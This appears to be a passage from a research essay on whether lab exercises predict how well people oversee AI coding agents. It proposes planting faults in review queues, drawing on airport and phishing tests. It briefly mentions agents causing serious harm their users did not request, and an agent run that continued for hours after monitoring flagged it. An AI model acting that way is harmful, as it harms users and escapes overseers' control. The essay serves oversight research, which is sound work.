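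In the substitute task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In the real decision, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and explanations to help them. People favoured one explanation in the substitute task and the other in the real decision.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more, when predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
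| Trusted more, when making the decision | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the substitute task would have chosen the similar plates, which did help people catch errors. But the substitute task did not show this advantage, because people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations. Trust ratings from the real decision would have led the designer to choose the ingredients, even though people were worse at catching errors with them than with the similar plates.

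Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer demands more attention than judging a plate of food with the AI's help. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when judging the plate they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. An exercise that asks reviewers to describe what an agent did could have the same problem. They would have to read the agent's log to answer, but at work they could approve the result without opening the log.

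Repeating both experiments gave the same main results, so the reversal is probably real. It is less certain how often it happens with other tasks. The "real" decision was also realistic only by comparison, since online workers judged photographs of meals that nobody was going to eat.

Even a realistic decision has to be scored fairly. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, argue that studies often score people against a convenient record instead of what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. For example, a hospital's data may contain the cost of a patient's care, while the doctor is trying to judge how ill the patient is. A doctor who overrides the software's prediction may then get a bad score for a good decision. She may also have information that the software lacks, such as a test result that arrived a few minutes ago.

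Planted faults avoid part of this problem because the researcher knows the code is wrong. But the researcher still doesn't know whether finding the fault was worth the time. A developer who leaves a minor error in a prototype and spends the afternoon on a payment system may be overseeing her agents well, but a study of the prototype would record the error as missed.

### Months of use

Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, someone who has used it for six months has about 500 hours of experience, while most participants in an exercise spend an hour or two with an unfamiliar interface.

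Attention may fade within a single session. In a test with planted dangerous commands, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A trial that plants its fault in the first few minutes could therefore produce a catch rate about three times higher than the rate late in a long session. Part of the decline may reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

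People also change how they supervise over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by number of sessions. Newcomers approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

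That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user has caught an error. In a large sample of interruptions, 32% gave the agent missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users would also interrupt somewhat more once they stopped approving every step, since an agent that waits for approval each time gives them less reason to interrupt. And people who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session, so the most experienced users may differ from newcomers in more than practice.

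Using an agent for a long time could make people less able to oversee it, as well as less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, and add that people who start with an agent may never learn to check its work. Their evidence, drawn from several fields, includes an essay-writing study in which people who used a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. This is far from showing that a programmer's reviews get worse over several years.

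People also learn from experience where to look for mistakes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. One said that a sense of what the agent usually got wrong helped them decide how to guide it. A newcomer in an exercise may read every line and still miss the kind of mistake a regular user would check for first. A short session probably overstates how attentive people are on the job, but it may therefore understate how well they direct their attention.

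### Something to lose

People in exercises can usually make mistakes without harming anyone. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they checked production code more strictly than prototypes. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

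Experiments support the general idea that people take more care with tasks they consider important. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to find cancers in mammograms. Participants missed fewer cancers when the researchers first stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people looking for a letter among other letters, but not people looking for cancer. Kunar and colleagues expected this difference because a search for cancer already gives people a reason to care.

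A bonus for catching faults might also reduce the effect of a low base rate, but not remove it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned unequal rewards. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

Being more careful doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. In another of Kunar's experiments, some people were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. They went on to miss fewer cancers than people given no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer was not significantly different. An overseer who is afraid of making a mistake may likewise stop more of an AI's actions, both harmful and harmless, without getting better at telling them apart.

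Low stakes probably make exercises understate both how many faults people would stop in important work and how much sound work they would hold up. Exercises are less misleading about routine work, where a real mistake may also do little harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. Users must have rejected some of those plans because they preferred another approach, but the contrast suggests that people who approve one kind of request without much thought aren't necessarily careless about everything.

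### Knowing it is a test

Most people try harder when they know someone is assessing them. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. This makes the result more worrying, because developers working alone might be even less attentive. But a tester may reasonably assume that a company wouldn't let her damage anything during a paid study. That assumption would make her less careful than she is on her own computer, and its effect can't be separated from the effect of the low stakes.

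The method of observation can change behaviour too. Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to talk through their reasoning while they judged the plates of food. Eight preferred the explanation that showed similar plates, whereas most people who had made the same decisions in silence preferred the one that listed ingredients. People have to pay attention to an explanation to talk about it, so these 11 seem to have behaved more like those who had to predict the AI's answers. They were mostly graduate students, unlike the online participants, which may explain some of the difference.

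Requiring players to explain their choices can change how they make them. A team that argues over an AI's recommendation in front of a notetaker may examine it more thoroughly than the same people would in an ordinary meeting. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking for reasons after the decision, although people's memories of their reasons are unreliable.

Interviews have a related weakness, since developers may want to sound responsible. Twelve of the 17 whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers. Reassuringly, they still admitted to shortcuts, and they probably checked no more than they said they did.

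### Students and professionals

Volunteers without the relevant training are cheap to recruit but often perform worse than professionals would. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects in the Python tasks than beginners did. An exercise with novices will therefore tend to understate how many faults professionals catch in their own field.

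An exercise with novices may still show correctly why people miss faults. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far rare targets shifted their criterion for reporting one. The radiologists who missed rare targets in Evans's study had between five and 30 years' experience with breast images, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners among the other professionals who miss them. Expertise helps people recognise a fault, but it doesn't seem to stop them from expecting to find none.

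AI agents let experts work outside their expertise. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the model's use of a software library they had never used. In an exercise that simulates such work, a moderately skilled participant could be a better stand-in for these developers than an expert working on a familiar task.

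### The rest of the working day

Participants in an exercise usually supervise one agent and have nothing else to do. At work, the amount of material affects how people check it. Developers complained to Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had a lot of code to read and that it felt unfamiliar because they hadn't written it. Each correction added to the reading, because an agent asked to fix one line might change others and the developers had to review the code again.

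They had developed four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

The second shortcut is the one that failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' Python tasks. The interviews show that experienced developers rely on the same kind of evidence at work, but they don't show how often it misleads them. The two studies together are stronger evidence than either is alone.

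The developers interviewed also did work that most exercises leave out. Before giving an agent a task, they wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must never take and divided large jobs into parts that they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the parts were small enough to check afterwards. An exercise that gives everyone the same agent and instructions doesn't measure how well people prevent faults, so it may make a careful developer's oversight look worse than it is.

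People check less of an agent's work on larger jobs. On Anthropic's service for businesses that build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An exercise with a ten-step task would suit most of those systems, but not an agent that runs overnight.

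An exercise can match a real AI system's accuracy without matching its overseers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A researcher who copied only a real system's accuracy could therefore give participants about a third more or a quarter less to check than its actual overseers have.

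Every participant in the test of planted commands had to answer the prompt, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of the people who used the command-line version had also written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules approve almost any command. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people caught 13.6% of those they saw, the sessions without prompts would alone reduce the overall catch rate to about 10%. The real figure could be higher if people mostly switch prompts off where an agent can do little damage.

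### The employer

An employer's choices affect oversight before anyone reviews a command. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they couldn't choose their agent's model because another team had set up the agent. Managers can also decide how everyone's agent asks for permission. Anthropic says that Garner Health applied automatic review to all 550 employees. An exercise misses this influence if it lets participants choose their own settings or measures how they respond to prompts that their employer has turned off.

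An employer may praise people for finishing quickly and also blame them when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes a company using Claude Code where engineers hated approving prompts, but skipping permissions seemed too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One developer read every line of code partly because colleagues would ask about it in meetings.

The evidence is too thin to say which pressure is stronger. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for rich technology companies, where the cost of running an agent hardly affected their decisions. Someone whose employer limits spending might not ask the agent to rerun its tests. A researcher can send participants a message from an invented manager who wants the work by five o'clock, but can't easily reproduce the fear of a bad annual review.

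### Same direction, different size

Field data can't simply replace exercises, because people at work choose how to supervise. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But developers weren't randomly assigned to these methods, so the ones who approved by hand may have had riskier work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The experiment with planted commands is less realistic but makes a fairer comparison, since it gave people and the automatic reviewer the same commands.

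In a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments don't need to resemble life because their purpose is to test what a theory predicts or to find out whether something can happen at all. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's finding that infant monkeys preferred clinging to a soft cloth "mother" over a wire one that gave milk. Monkeys don't face that choice in the wild, but the result counted against the theory that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them.

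Mook's defence also applies to several of the exercises on oversight. Skitka's study didn't need pilots to show that boredom alone couldn't explain the missed events, and the Python studies could show that testing code may not reveal its defect without using tasks from real jobs. The defence doesn't help someone who wants to predict how many dangerous commands a company's developers will approve next year, because that question is about a particular place.

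Researchers who use driving simulators say a simulator has absolute validity if an effect is the same size as on the road, and relative validity if it only goes in the same direction. Suppose a clearer display raises the overseer's d′ from 2.12 to 2.5. With a criterion of 0.22, as in an exercise full of faults, she would catch 85% of them instead of 80%. With a criterion of 1.2, as in a job where faults are rare, she would catch 52% instead of 44%. The exercise overstates both catch rates and understates the improvement, but it still shows which display is better.

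Relative validity isn't guaranteed either. Buçinca's substitute task reversed people's preferences, and the SIGNAL wargame and a survey gave different results on whether smaller nuclear weapons made people more willing to use them. A result is more likely to keep its direction if participants make the same decision as a real overseer, with the same information and the same freedom to ignore that information. We should also be more confident in an exercise's results when they match results from the field, as they do on rare cancers and on misplaced faith in tests that pass.

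| Difference from the job | Likely error in the exercise | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are common | Overstates the share of faults people catch and how often a stop is justified | People become less willing to report a fault when faults are rare |
| Participants do a substitute task | Can favour the wrong design | The design people trust most may not help them catch errors |
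| Use lasts hours, not months | Overstates attention, but may understate knowledge of the agent's habits | A catch rate from the start of a session may not hold at the end |
| Mistakes cost nothing | Understates care in important work | Stressing a task's importance can reduce misses |
| People know they are being tested | Usually overstates care | People can miss an obvious danger even when they know someone is assessing them |
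| Participants are novices | Understates how many faults experts catch in their own field | Professionals also miss rare targets |
| There is one agent and no other work | Overstates attention, but leaves out faults that people prevent in advance | Passing tests can reassure people without revealing the fault |
| There is no employer | Could go either way | None yet about how deadlines or company rules affect checking |

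## Tests placed inside real work

Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. By contrast, researchers tested radiologists by planting mammograms in their normal screening, where they had their usual equipment and workload. Airports and large companies routinely run tests like this, and the method could also work for people who review AI agents.

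### Fictional weapons at the airport

Screeners who inspect baggage X-rays almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how this worked at a European airport.

A screener logs in at the X-ray machine and usually works there for about 20 minutes before moving to another position. The software occasionally adds a fictional bomb, gun or knife to a bag's image. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the image included a fictional item. If it did, she inspects the same bag again without that item. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives. The software records each fictional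 item as a hit or a miss, and these results accumulate over months to give her hit rate.

Screeners at this airport knew about the tests, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise them.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, since some fictional items are much easier to spot than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a certain number of tests has reliability r₁, then k times as many tests should have reliability:

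r₂ = kr₁ / [1 + (k − 1)r₁]

In the first six months, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and the formula implies that this takes 159 tests. The airport's data matched the formula closely.

By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 324 tests per screener, and fewer than a fifth of screeners had done that many. The average hit rate had risen so high that there was little difference between screeners left to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. The airport had two sets of about 1,000 images, one for each type of X-ray machine, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years. Some images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is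 Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images, and 24% contained visible artifacts.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. They compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle such items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose hit rate on fictional items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real one, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

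Hit rates were higher for fictional items than for real ones. The fictional tests ran throughout, so the gap is unlikely to come from screeners expecting to find something more at some times than at others. The fictional items were probably easier to spot. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners or track a trend, but someone who catches 90% of fictional weapons may not catch 90% of real ones.

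Airports use these tests partly to improve detection, because people tend to miss rare targets. The study didn't compare different test frequencies, so it can't show how much the tests improve detection. The software also couldn't measure false alarms, which are needed to calculate d′, because screeners press the same button when they see an oversized bottle of water.

### Fake phishing emails

Many companies test their employees with simulated phishing, harmless emails that imitate attempts to steal passwords. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun did this for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company. They recorded who clicked, who went on to do something dangerous such as entering a password, and who reported the email.

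Companies often show a short lesson to anyone who falls for a test. In this experiment, the lessons didn't make employees more resistant to phishing, and could make them more susceptible. Warnings on suspicious emails helped. Employees also reported suspicious emails fast enough to reveal new phishing campaigns, and they kept reporting over long periods.

Tóth and Dubniczky (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found a more encouraging result. They sent over 13,000 test emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 organisations during a year of continuous training, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. Both findings may be right, because the programmes differed. But a comparison with untrained staff would be stronger evidence for training than a fall over time, because employees may just have learned what the test emails look like.

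Click data can also make useless training look effective. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 10% chance of clicking on any test email. About 100 click on the first one and receive training. Only about ten of those 100 will click on the next one, even if the training taught them nothing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that click records mix lasting differences between people with real changes in behaviour, and that clicks also determine who gets trained. To find out whether extra training works, a company that tests the people who review its AI would need to choose at random who receives it.

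### Pilots who don't know what is coming

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but they often know which emergency to expect. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this practice prepares pilots for real emergencies. Eighteen Boeing 747 pilots faced a stall, a sudden change in wind and an engine failure, either as they would in training or unexpectedly. They handled the familiar versions well, but their actions and decisions varied much more when the events were unexpected.

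The experiment was small, and the researchers didn't report checking whether the unexpected events surprised the pilots. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so the difference could be larger in a real flight. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

A scheduled drill shows whether a pilot can carry out a procedure, but not whether she would realise it was needed, because she knows in advance that she will need it. The same is true of an engineer who joins a scheduled exercise on runaway agents. An unannounced test at night would show whether the engineer recognises the problem, and also whether an alert reaches anyone, whether that person has permission to stop the agent, and how long each step takes.

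Those delays can be long even when the alert works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In a scheduled exercise, the engineers would probably have had the right people and permissions ready.

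### A planted fault in the review queue

*Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing its work. An employer may take a long time to notice this. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, a developer who reviews 40 changes a week will wait about six months, on average, to see one. Planted faults would give her employer much earlier evidence of whether she is really reviewing the changes.

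Suppose a company has ten developers who review code written by AI agents. A few people outside the team prepare faults based on past incidents, such as a billing function that ignores refunds. Software picks a change at random, adds a fault to a copy of it, and puts the copy in a developer's queue. After she approves or rejects the copy, a message reveals the test and shows her the fault. A colleague then reviews the original change as usual, because the developer has already read most of it and might skim it the second time.

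Approving the faulty copy must have no effect. The system that releases approved code should refuse any change on the testers' list, whatever the developer or the agent does. The fault should also be harmless in case that block fails. For example, a planted deletion command can name a folder that doesn't exist, and the faulty billing function can use invented accounts. Permission prompts are easier to test safely because the software can change the displayed text without creating a dangerous command. Anthropic's test with hired testers worked this way.

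Immediately revealing the test keeps the developer from building on faulty code or raising a false alarm with her colleagues. It may also make her more careful for the next few hours, so the tests should come at irregular intervals.

A more serious danger is that people dismiss real faults as tests. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no fictional item. A developer who rejects a change and sees no message saying it was a test could make the same mistake. The company needs a rule that someone investigates every rejected change that wasn't a test, just as airport staff search the bag.

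This design measures only the last stage of oversight, human review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. If the software flagged 90% of planted faults, the filters passed on half of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of what reached them, the system would catch 36% of the faults. Testing the whole system requires planting faults in the agents' work before the software examines it.

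### How long the test would take

To estimate a detection rate p to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company needs about this many planted faults:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

The formula gives an n of 62 if reviewers catch 80% of faults and 97 if they catch half. Because 97 is the largest n it can give, a company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate should plan for that number.

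| Who reviews | Items a week | Share that are tests | Tests a week | Time to reach 97 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 4.7 years |
| Ten developers | 400 | 1% | 4 | 24 weeks |
| Ten developers | 400 | 2% | 8 | 12 weeks |
| People who review Anthropic's flagged records | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 3.7 years |
| The same people | 50 | 10% | 5 | 19 weeks |

The team of ten could get a useful estimate in about six months, but detecting a decline would take longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the team would need about 80 tests before the fall and 80 after it, which would take 40 weeks at four tests a week.

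These figures assume that every planted fault is different. If the company instead used only ten faults about ten times each, and two people's results on the same fault had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would grow from ten points to about 17. Developers would probably also warn each other about faults they had seen. The choice of faults matters a lot too, because some are much harder to find than others, as in the Python experiment.

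A higher test rate produces results sooner but changes the work more. If one change in 1,000 has a real fault, a 1% test rate would mean that developers see about 11 faults per 1,000 changes instead of one. If the overseer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.12, only wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible, her best policy would catch about 1% of faults without the tests and 14% with them. Few people would follow such a policy exactly, but the difference shows that even a 1% test rate could change behaviour considerably.

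This objection is strongest against a company that tests for six months and then stops, because its reviewers may become less careful once the tests end. If the tests continue, the detection rate measures how well reviewers perform under them, and any extra alertness also helps catch real faults. The company should still check whether reviewers have started to reject good work more often. A higher test rate may also be reasonable for Anthropic's flagged records, since problems are presumably more common there than in ordinary work.

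### Telling the reviewers

Secret tests could make developers feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The company can reduce this risk by explaining the programme in advance, including what it records and who sees the results, and keeping only the timing secret. Airport screeners already work under these conditions. If researchers want to publish the results, they should ask for separate consent and let people withdraw their data.

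The company should also be reluctant to judge individuals. Screeners needed an average of 214 tests to reach a reliability of 0.8. The number for developers could be quite different, but at 0.4 tests a week, one developer would take about ten years to reach 214. A manager who disciplined someone for missing two planted faults would mostly be punishing bad luck. The consultant Leigh Coney, quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

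### Whether anyone has done it

No organisation appears to have published a test of this kind on the people who review its AI agents, though some companies may have run one privately. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run or publicly shared one on the people who handle what AI companies' monitoring software flags. Apollo had planted failures in real records of agents' work to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but had not tested the human reviewers. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

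Similar tests are compulsory in some other fields. US law requires them for airport screeners, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know alongside real patients' samples. For AI oversight, such tests are so far mostly recommended rather than required. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. TinyFish, a software vendor's magazine, describes planting errors in AI-assisted healthcare work, but its description isn't evidence of how well reviewers perform.

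Companies can also check oversight without planting anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking defects in AI-generated work, including whether a person had reviewed the work and when someone found the defect. This would reveal some of the defects that reviewers missed, but not those that nobody ever finds.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can. Such an audit involves no deception and could expose a team that approves work it doesn't understand. But the team could study the work between the invitation and the meeting, so a good explanation wouldn't show that anyone had understood the work when they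 approved it.
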